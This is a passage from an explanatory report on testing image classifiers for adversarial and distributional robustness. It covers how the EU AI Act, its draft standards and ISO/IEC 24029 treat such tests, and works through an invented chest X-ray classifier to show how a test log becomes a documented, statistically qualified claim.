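The trend is a straight line once each accuracy p is converted to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose the line lowers this value by 1. A model with 90% accuracy on the original data then has a predicted accuracy of 76.8% on the new data. If it actually scores 80%, its effective robustness is the difference, 3.2 points. A second model that scores 95% on the original data and 87% on the new data is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is slightly negative because its predicted accuracy on the new data is 87.5%.

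The measure needs a baseline that represents a model's training data. The ImageNet test set does this less well for large pretrained models, which often learn from web images instead of ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts* therefore fits one line for models trained on ImageNet and another for models trained on a collection of 15 million web images. With only one baseline, a model could appear unusually robust just because its training data resembled the new images more than the original ones.

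Models that beat the trend are rare. *Models Out of Line* (2022) compared many models and shifts and found that no single measure, including accuracy on the original data, always predicted performance on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) identifies two cases in which the trend breaks. When someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, models with similar original accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on the shifted data. Gaussian noise also breaks the trend, probably because it varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. In the paper's test with noise that had the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was much easier to predict.

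Adversarial training can even make networks more vulnerable to natural shifts in the data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy, even after allowing for their lower accuracy on ImageNet. The difference disappeared for shifts that kept the usual links between objects and their surroundings. The study concludes that adversarial training makes networks rely more on such incidental cues.

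This is compatible with the idea that robust training removes unreliable features, because the two findings concern different kinds of reliability. A small perturbation cannot easily make a kitchen look like a forest, so a background can be robust in the adversarial sense. But it stops being useful for recognizing an object when someone photographs that object in another room.

Other training methods have a similar limitation. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) separates shifts that introduce a new style, such as sketches instead of cartoons, from shifts that change how a feature, such as a digit's colour, relates to the label. It cites evidence that methods that do well on one kind of shift tend to do badly on the other. A good score on fog or sketches is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well when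 the relation between a feature and the label changes.

### Small benchmark images and large photographs

Most robustness research uses CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz and colleagues (2021) argue that results on such small images are a misleading guide to results on larger ones. They also object that AutoAttack alters images so strongly that a simple program can detect the changes.

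The same L-infinity budget allows a larger L2 perturbation on a larger image. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 12.2, seven times the maximum on a CIFAR-10 image. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 halves this to 6.1, which is still three and a half times the CIFAR-10 maximum at 8/255. A robustness score on one dataset cannot be converted into a score on the other, because the number of classes, the training data and the networks differ as well.

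To measure detection, Lorenz and colleagues multiply an attack's success rate by the share of its images that a detector misses:

success after detection = success rate × share missed

In one of their tests, AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, but one type of detector missed fewer than 1% of the altered images, so the attack's success rate after detection was also below 1%. This is a reasonable criticism of AutoAttack as a simulation of a real attacker who has to avoid notice. It does not show that a model with a detector is safe, because AutoAttack does not try to avoid detection. Tramèr and colleagues defeated a noise-based detector with an adaptive attack that did.

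Another objection to AutoAttack is that it cannot distinguish between models without robust training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities, used FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack reduced almost all such models to below 10% accuracy. The weaker attacks leave enough correct answers to rank these models, but the ranking may reflect only how well each model resists weak attacks. Two changes in training raised robustness under the weaker attacks and made no difference under AutoAttack, though neither result was statistically significant.

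### When a score does carry over

One case follows from the definition. If every perturbation in a set S′ also belongs to S, then on the same data

R(f, D, S′) ≥ R(f, D, S)

A model's robust accuracy at 8/255 is a minimum for its robust accuracy at 4/255 and for its accuracy under random noise that never exceeds 8/255. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) uses this relationship to treat adversarial robustness as a lower bound for robustness to some common corruptions, but adds that there is no such bound when the natural change does not match the norm in the test. Fog, for example, changes most pixels by far more than 8/255.

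The inequality applies to true robust accuracy, not to measured scores. If accuracy measured with an attack is 60% at 8/255 but true accuracy is 40%, true accuracy at 4/255 could be 50%. A certificate avoids this problem.

Models' rankings carry over to new data and other attacks better than their scores do. In *OODRobustBench*, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models with the best original scores were still in the top ten when Li and colleagues averaged the results for new data and other attacks. A developer can therefore use the original score to narrow down a long list of candidates. It is much less useful for choosing between the last few, because their scores are close together and they are more likely to depart from the trend.

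A ranking of models at one level of severity may not hold at the next. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model's advantage under one shift can vanish when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger. Large pretrained models had the same weakness, although further training on the shift they handled poorly made them significantly more robust in general. Romanou and colleagues found in 2026 that a single type of edit often changed the ranking of language models.

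An operator may have plenty of images from a new source but no correct labels for them. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer on attacked images, which requires no labels. Agreement on the original images closely predicted agreement on new ones, with an R² of 0.99 for a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.95 for one type of noise. Earlier work had used a similar pattern to estimate ordinary accuracy on unlabelled data, and Li and colleagues expect it to work for robust accuracy too. Both trials used CIFAR-10. The noise result is more encouraging, because noise was one of the shifts for which the original score alone was a poor guide.

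## What laws and standards require of robustness tests

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. It is also high-risk if it could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The duty falls on the provider, which is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. It leaves such details to technical standards, and the standards most relevant to robustness tests are still drafts or plans.

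### Accidents and attacks

Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Its fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems.

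The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It explicitly names adversarial examples, attacks on training data and attempts to extract confidential information. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

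Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret paragraph 4 as covering problems with unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering those with intentional causes. Under this interpretation, the Act mostly treats what researchers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity, and treats robustness to noise or unfamiliar data as robustness.

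A provider needs different tests for the two paragraphs, since random noise rarely exposes the failures that an attack does. A certificate can serve both purposes for perturbations up to the size it covers, but fog or a new camera usually changes an image by more than that.

The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds and a 2020 Commission white paper treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 still includes resistance to manipulation under "technical robustness", which Nolte and colleagues see as a leftover of the older view.

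They also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition of cybersecurity covers accidental as well as deliberate causes. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. It is unclear which law's definition of cybersecurity then applies.

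The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements, gives providers another way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Under its Article 12, available as Better Regulation's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting them if, among other conditions, the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own essential requirements. This does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider still has to show that the system copes with noise and faults.

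### Duties for systems, tests for models

The AI Act regulates systems, but machine-learning research mostly tests models. Nolte and colleagues list this mismatch among the main practical difficulties with Article 15. A provider who tests only the model would miss image-scaling attacks, which happen before the image reaches the model, and overstate the risk from errors that the rest of the system corrects.

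Paragraph 4 also allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. A model's robust accuracy does not account for these measures. For example, if a medical image classifier refers doubtful scans to a doctor, the relevant test is whether it refers the scans it would otherwise misclassify.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the models themselves if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Adversarial testing here covers more than small input perturbations. The Act's example is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour with whatever inputs they like.

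### What the provider has to record

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system meets the legal requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, several of which concern robustness tests:

- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the test data
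- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and the other requirements
- test logs and test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible
- the cybersecurity measures
- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this system
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of the solutions adopted instead

Under Article 13, the instructions for use given to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels.

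The level of robustness a deployer can expect may differ widely from the level tested, as *OODRobustBench* showed for images from new sources. A deployer with such images would learn little from a score on the original test set.

### When the duties start

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed these duties because the standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are:

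| High-risk systems | Article 15 and related duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | Provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The first group's date was originally 2 August 2026, so those providers have gained 16 months.

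Other systems that are on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company can keep selling new units of the same type and model under this exemption if the first unit was on the market before that date. The recital on the exemption does not define a significant change. This matters because Rice and colleagues found that further training can reduce robustness without any change to the architecture.

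Article 15 does not apply directly to some of the systems most common in robustness research. The AI Act lists the laws on cars and civil aviation in Section B of Annex I, and products under those laws follow the rules of their own sector. An altered stop sign that fools a car is therefore mainly a matter for vehicle regulation. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws.

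The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, to the same section. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, a machine that meets the AI Act's harmonised standards will also benefit from them under the Machinery Regulation.

### How a standard creates a presumption

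A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and whose reference it has published in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can challenge this presumption with evidence that the system falls short. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who does not follow them must demonstrate compliance another way.

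The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a provider who follows a cybersecurity standard gains no presumption about robustness to noise. The Commission's request for standards lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to help write the standards.

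The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, missed that date. In July 2026, Luxembourg's standards authority published a status list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Of the main European standards it lists in support of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, only EN 18286, on quality management, had been published. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

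The documents most relevant to robustness tests are at very different stages:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft of May 2026, sent out for comment |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project opened in August 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project opened in August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer-vision systems | In development |
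| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness tests for neural networks | Published in 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods, such as verifiers | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft of December 2025 |

The first four are European projects that support the AI Act ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The last three are international and do not create a presumption by themselves.

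To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC aim to deliver the standards by the end of 2026 and allow direct publication after a successful vote at the comment stage, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. Direct publication could speed up the cybersecurity draft. The robustness standard is unlikely to meet the 2026 target if its project opened only in August.

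### The cybersecurity draft

The draft prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is the European document closest to small-perturbation tests. It supports Article 15(5) and therefore covers deliberate attacks. The draft entered the comment stage on 7 May 2026, so its text may still change, and its catalogue page, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists it as not harmonised.

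The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This differs from the definition common in research. It compares the input with a typical one, not necessarily with a particular original that the model classified correctly. It concerns failures of the whole system, so a wrong label that other software corrects might not count. It also specifies no norm or budget, so it leaves open what "small" means.

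The draft separately defines model evasion as an attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. The change to the input does not have to be small. For example, a coloured patch in a robot's camera view is a large perturbation under the usual norms, so it may not be an adversarial example under the draft's first definition, but it can still be model evasion. The Act itself describes adversarial examples and model evasion together as inputs designed to cause a mistake, with no limit on size. A provider who tests only small perturbations has therefore not covered every attack in paragraph 5.

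The draft's chapter on verification and testing includes a section on adversarial testing, with headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and making assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These are all parts of a threat model. Other sections cover red-team testing, the lifecycle events that trigger a test, and acceptance criteria. Another chapter covers documentation, including the instructions for use. The headings match the main decisions a tester has to make, but they don't show how strong an attack must be or which result is good enough.

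Two general principles in the introduction limit what a provider can claim and what an authority can expect. The first is that techniques are not equally mature for all systems. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The second is that the measures cannot guarantee protection against every possible attack. A provider who follows the final standard could benefit from a presumption of conformity even though a better attack would succeed.

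### The missing standard on robustness

No finished European standard covers paragraph 4, and sources are inconsistent about the number of the planned one. The draft belongs to the EN 18229 series, the AI trustworthiness framework. The Serbian standards catalogue, ISS (2025), lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. The Luxembourg list of July 2026 has no part on robustness and lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. StandICT's *AI trustworthiness framework* also describes Part 2 as transparency.

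The catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, explains most of the disagreement. Its newest entry on the subject, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists robustness as Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026. DIN opened a project for accuracy, now Part 4, on the same day. An older entry still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract describes transparency. The committee most likely split the old Part 2 and gave its number to another subject. If so, the August date marks a new project number, and the drafters can build on the earlier draft.

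The change can mislead providers who rely on older guidance. For example, a non-binding guide to robustness from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, singles out prEN 18229-2 as an important technical reference, but a provider who looks up that number now may find a standard on transparency. AESIA plans to update the guide as the standards develop.

### What the international series adds

The 24029 series from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, covers test methods in more detail. Part 1 gives only an overview. Its European version is a technical report, which contains no requirements and cannot create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. Part 2 covers proofs of robustness. A catalogue entry for its planned European version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, records no step after January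 2023.

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) covers statistical methods. The draft requires an organisation to define the conditions in which it will use the system, the perturbations it will test and the largest acceptable loss. The organisation must set its thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. It must then test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A camera system that copes with low light and motion blur separately may still fail when they occur together.

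The draft also addresses two gaps in ordinary benchmark tests. The organisation must compare the results for each part of the intended domain with a threshold for that part, so that weak results in one part are not missed when the average is good. It should also check whether moving the model to different hardware or less precise arithmetic has affected its robustness. After deployment, the organisation must repeat the assessment on new data, more often where the risk is higher.

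A system passes a test based on a fall in performance if the fall is smaller than the threshold. This rule alone cannot show that a system is good. A classifier that always returns the same label for ten equally common classes has 10% accuracy with or without perturbations, so it passes with any positive threshold. The rule therefore needs a separate minimum for accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

The short section on adversarial robustness uses a different measure, the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. For the record CIFAR-10 model, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a measured robust accuracy of 73.71%, the two measures give

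fall in accuracy: 93.68 − 73.71 = 19.97 points

misclassification rate: 100 − 73.71 = 26.29%

If the threshold were 25 in both cases, the model would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

The draft names FGSM and PGD as possible attacks but does not require either, and it sets no minimum attack strength. This section of the draft uses "can" throughout, which in standards marks a possibility, while "shall" marks a requirement. Setting a threshold in advance does not make up for a weak attack. The ensemble-diversity defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested had a misclassification rate of 51.6% in its original evaluation and 100% under better attacks, so it would have met a 60% limit in the first test but not in the second.

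An organisation can also start a project without a threshold, measure a baseline during development and base the threshold on that. This is sensible where nobody knows what performance is achievable, but it lets a developer set a threshold that the system already meets, so the written justification becomes the main safeguard.

### A taxonomy and a sector regulator

AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. It classes attacks that change an input to a trained model as evasion, and names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main classes of defence against them that have proved resilient. The taxonomy can help a tester describe a threat model,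 but it sets no pass mark, so a tester cannot comply with it as with a product standard.

The 2024 machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes a model's stability, meaning that small input changes do not upset its output, from its robustness in adverse conditions. Applicants must verify both. They must first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and then show stability across all of it. This is more demanding than reporting a score on a fixed set of test images, because applicants must justify that their tests cover the stated conditions. However, the guidance leaves numerical limits largely to the applicant and the regulator.

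### Should standards set the numbers?

Tamponi and colleagues criticize the AI Act for setting general robustness goals without metrics or acceptable limits, and argue that the planned standards are too general to supply them. Two providers of similar systems could choose different perturbations and thresholds and both claim to comply. Article 15(2) of the Act addresses part of the problem by instructing the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

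Past experience with self-chosen tests supports the complaint. Croce and Hein re-tested published models and found lower robust accuracy than reported for nearly all of them. Those models came from researchers whose claims other researchers could check. A provider whose product launch depends on the result has a stronger reason to stop at a weak attack, and outsiders may not have access to the model.

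A general standard could not simply adopt the perturbation budgets commonly used in research, because they do not suit text or printed patches and can be too large for some images. The acceptable loss of accuracy also depends on the use, so a threshold for a photo-sorting program would be too lenient for a clinical system. If a standard set one number for all systems, some providers would pass a test that had little to do with their risks.

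Test methods fixed in a standard also become outdated quickly. If a standard made one version of AutoAttack the official test, a model that resisted that suite would pass even if an adaptive attack would defeat it. The cybersecurity draft avoids this problem by allowing alternative measures, but someone must be able to judge the provider's justification for them.

Tamponi and colleagues propose layered guidance as a compromise. General standards would set shared principles and terms. Standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and help providers choose suitable tests. A public repository would hold current methods, benchmarks and results from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under an authority's supervision. Providers could propose new methods and share what they learned, so the repository could change faster than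 a formal standard. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC allows for specifications for particular sectors where appropriate.

The proposal would take considerable work. Each field needs experts who understand both its risks and adversarial testing, and the standards bodies are already late with the general documents. Developers can also tune a model to pass a public benchmark. Requiring an adaptive attack would reduce this risk in any field, because the tester would have to design the attack around the system's defences. A general standard could require this now without setting a budget, and leave the choice of perturbations and acceptable losses to the standards for each field.

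## Turning a test result into a documented claim

The AI Act leaves providers to choose their own robustness tests and to justify the choice in the technical documentation. An invented example shows how much such an entry can claim. A company sells software that sorts chest X-rays into ten categories, one of which is "no finding". It tests the classifier on 1,000 scans, using attacks that may change each pixel by up to 3/255. The test log gives these totals:

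| Result | Scans |
|---|---|
| Wrong label on the unchanged scan | 80 |
| Right label on the unchanged scan, wrong label under at least one attack | 220 |
| Right label on the unchanged scan and under every attack | 700 |

### From the log to a percentage

The classifier gets 920 of the 1,000 unchanged scans right, so its clean accuracy is 92%. Its measured robust accuracy is 70%. For 300 of the scans, the company has an input within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. For 80 of these, that input is the unchanged scan. Robust accuracy on this sample is therefore at most 70%, and this upper bound has no statistical uncertainty because it comes from counting known failures. The true figure may be lower, since the attacks may have missed failures among the other 700 scans.

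Sampling error matters once the company makes a claim about scans it did not test. If it drew the 1,000 scans at random from a hospital's archive, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 · √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points either way. Accuracy under the same attacks across the whole archive is therefore probably between 67.2% and 72.8%. Only the upper end of this range also limits robust accuracy. If a better attack broke 100 of the 700 surviving scans, the measured figure would drop to 60%, far below the range, although the company had calculated the margin correctly.

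NIST's *New Report*, on statistics for language-model benchmarks, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. An entry should state which kind of accuracy it reports.

The formula also assumes that the scans are independent. If the company had taken ten scans from each of 100 patients, and a patient's scans always passed or failed together, the sample would be equivalent to only 100 independent scans and the margin would be 9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that, on real language-model tests, allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error.

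The simple formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If all 1,000 scans had survived, it would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would give a lower limit of 99.6%. The Wilson interval was one of the two methods that did best for pass/fail scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). At 70%, the simple formula and the Wilson interval give nearly the same range.

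The ceiling and the margin do not apply to another hospital's scans, and a larger sample from the first hospital would not change that. *OODRobustBench* showed that images from a new source can lower robust accuracy by far more than this margin.

### What another tester needs to know

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and added one more after a survey. Many of them concern what an auditor should write down. For the X-ray classifier, the entry might read:

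| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Classifier 2.3, with a checksum of its weights; contrast-correction software 1.8 from an outside supplier |
| Data and selection | 1,000 scans drawn at random, one per patient, from 41,000 taken at one hospital in 2025; none used in training; two radiologists agreed on each label |
| Threat model | The attacker has the complete model and can edit the image file; up to 3/255 per pixel, because larger changes might hide a faint sign of disease; any wrong label counts |
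| Attacks and settings | APGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps; APGD with targeted DLR, 9 runs of 100 steps; Square Attack, 5,000 queries; PGD adapted to the contrast correction, 5 runs of 200 steps; program versions and random seeds on file |
| Computation | At most about 9,000 passes through the model per scan |
| Checks for gradient masking | Accuracy fell to 0% with an unlimited budget; Square Attack broke no scan that the other attacks had missed |
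| Failures found | 220 altered scans on file, of which 40 changed a finding to "no finding" |
| Acceptance threshold | Lower end of the 95% range at 65% or more under the listed attacks, set before the test; the risk analysis assumes that at most 35% of altered scans get a wrong label |
| Not tested | Other hospitals, larger changes, rotations, the doctor's review |
| Events that require a new test | New weights, contrast software, hospital or scanner; a new attack that might be stronger |

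The entry should include program versions because two implementations of the same attack can give very different results, as *AttackBench* found with APGD. It should also include the outside supplier's software, a requirement Owotogbe and colleagues added after two survey respondents raised the issue. If the company cannot inspect that software, the entry should explain how this limits the conclusion.

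Failed attacks do not prove robustness, so the company's threshold applies only to accuracy under the listed attacks. The entry has to specify whether the measured accuracy or the lower end of its range must meet the threshold. With a threshold of 68%, the measured 70% would pass, but the lower end, 67.2%, would fail.

The survey gives the list of requirements some support. Its 128 respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the requirements in 81.2% of their ratings. The figure was 86.7% for the requirement to document evidence, risks and conclusions. However, 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

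### Weak and defensible wording

The same log can lead to very different sentences in the file:

| Weak | Defensible |
|---|---|
| The classifier is 70% robust to adversarial attacks. | On 1,000 scans from one hospital, version 2.3 gives the right label under every change of up to 3/255 per pixel for at most 70.0%. |
| The result is accurate to within 2.8 points. | For other scans from this hospital's 2025 archive, we estimate accuracy under the same attacks at 67.2% to 72.8% (95% confidence). Other attacks could lower it further. |
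| The classifier passed its robustness test. | Accuracy under the listed attacks met the threshold we had set before the test. |
| The system is protected against manipulated scans. | We tested the classifier and the contrast correction. We did not test larger changes, scans from other hospitals or the doctor's review. |

The defensible sentences are longer, but an outsider can check them. For example, finding a working perturbation for one of the 700 surviving scans would lower the ceiling to 69.9%. The weak sentences do not specify which changes they cover, so it is unclear what would refute them.

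### The test as part of an assurance case

A hospital can infer little about whether its patients are safe from a ceiling of 70%. An assurance case connects such evidence to a conclusion about the system. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard definition of an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. The definition comes from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a notation for drawing the case as a tree. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that GSN separates claims from evidence. A test report is evidence and makes no claim, so whoever writes the argument has to explain which claim the report supports and why.

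For the X-ray software, the main claim might be that nobody can delay urgent treatment by altering scan files. Three narrower claims could support it:

- Small changes rarely turn a finding into "no finding". The evidence is the attack test, in which this happened to 40 of 1,000 scans.
- The hospital detects altered files, and a doctor reads every "no finding" scan within a day. The evidence is a test of the files' digital signatures and the hospital's reading records.
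- The company notices and corrects failures after release. The evidence is logs and incident reports.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, similarly divides controls into development, deployment and post-deployment.

The company has to show that the safeguards work against the attacker in the test. Suppose the software also refers low-confidence scans to a doctor, and this rule catches 150 of the 220 altered scans. More than 70 altered scans could still get through, because the attacks were not designed to cause confident mistakes. An attacker who knows the rule would try to cause them, so the company has to test attacks on the classifier and the rule together. A digital signature is a more independent safeguard, since a perturbation that fools the classifier does not forge a signature.

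Monitoring can reveal a new scanner or a gradual loss of accuracy, but it may miss a successful attack, because the altered scan looks normal and the classifier may be confident in its answer. The absence of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes checks that a deployed system still performs as intended from audits of its resistance to manipulation. Owotogbe and colleagues want logs to record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, so that someone can later reconstruct an incident.

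### A proposal for repeatable checks

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose technical standards built on assurance cases and repeatable checks. The provider would link each claim to a test report or process record, state the remaining risk, and update the assurance case when it retrains the model or when the data or operating conditions change. Like Tamponi and colleagues, Bisconti and Galisai want sector-specific standards to supplement the general ones, and they would use the sector standards to set thresholds.

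AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input, so the proposal defines reproducibility as stable measurements. A tester fixes the random seeds and software versions to get a baseline, then measures how much the result varies under controlled changes. Providers would report confidence intervals and supply a packaged test environment that others can run. They would also publish a list of what they have not yet tested and a schedule for testing it.

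Attack tests fit this definition imperfectly. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the X-ray test with other random seeds and finds 695 surviving scans. It finds failures on 15 scans that had survived the first test but misses 10 of the failures the first laboratory found. The laboratories should not average their results, because each altered scan that the model misclassifies proves a failure. Together they have found failures on 235 scans, which leaves 685 and lowers the ceiling to 68.5%. Under a standard that required the two results to agree closely, a stronger attack could count as a failed replication.

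The proposal is a white paper and reports no trial of the scheme. Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that repeating a full evaluation after every update can be too expensive. They want the provider to decide and document in advance which changes require a full evaluation.

### When to test again

Owotogbe and colleagues call for a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, new attack methods and changes to safeguards. Survey respondents wanted the effort to depend on the risk, and one warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". A rule that matches the test to the change would save work:

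| Change | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new attack | The new attack, on the 700 surviving scans only |
| The company retrains the classifier | All attacks on all 1,000 scans |
| The supplier changes the contrast correction | All attacks, after redesigning the adapted one |
| The software goes to another hospital | All attacks on a new random sample from that hospital |
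| The company changes the referral rule | An attack on the classifier and the rule together |

After a new attack appears, the other 300 scans need no further test because the model and its known failures are unchanged. After retraining, the company can start with the 220 altered scans on file. This can quickly show that many still fail, but finding no failures establishes little because those perturbations were designed for the old weights. A full test is still necessary because further training can greatly reduce robustness, as Rice and colleagues found on ImageNet.

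Reusing the same scans makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 50 scans that used to survive now fail and 30 that used to fail now survive, so robust accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. With two separate samples, the margin on this difference would be about 4 points, and the fall could be due to chance. A calculation based on the 80 scans whose result changed gives a margin of about 1.7 points, so the fall is probably real. But developers who see the same scans after every update may start tuning the model to them, so the company should also keep a set that they never see.

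Each change can affect several claims in the assurance case. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) presents software that stores a case in a form other programs can search and update, with an example on the adversarial robustness of language models.

### Published assessments and what they leave out

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers that both report diagnostic accuracy before and after the images changed. One study tested a kidney cancer classifier with six attacks at three strengths each, and measured how often the attacks caused mistakes on 450 pieces of tissue images. Even if the images were independent, the margin of error on that rate would be up to 4.6 percentage points. The other study trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, but included no attacks. A file that has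 to cover both attacks and a change in image source would therefore need both results.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a procedure closer to a conformity assessment. An authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the perturbations to cover. A tester then adds random perturbations to sample images and estimates how often the model's label would change. The paper's example is an automatic emergency brake that must detect pedestrians despite glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The example is a proof of concept and does not certify a real system.

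The procedure leaves out deliberate attacks and images that the model already misclassifies without a perturbation. In the X-ray example, it would ignore the 80 scans with a wrong label from the start. It also needs far too much data for the chosen limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. To compute the upper bound, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If we treat the limit as a rate per image, as their pass rule does, a 99% confidence level requires

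n ≥ ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

even if the test finds no failures. The estimates for each image are also too imprecise for this purpose. In one check on a language model with typing errors, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That error of 0.17 points is small for most uses but 1.7 million times as large as a rate of one in a billion. The procedure is more realistic for limits such as one failure in a hundred.

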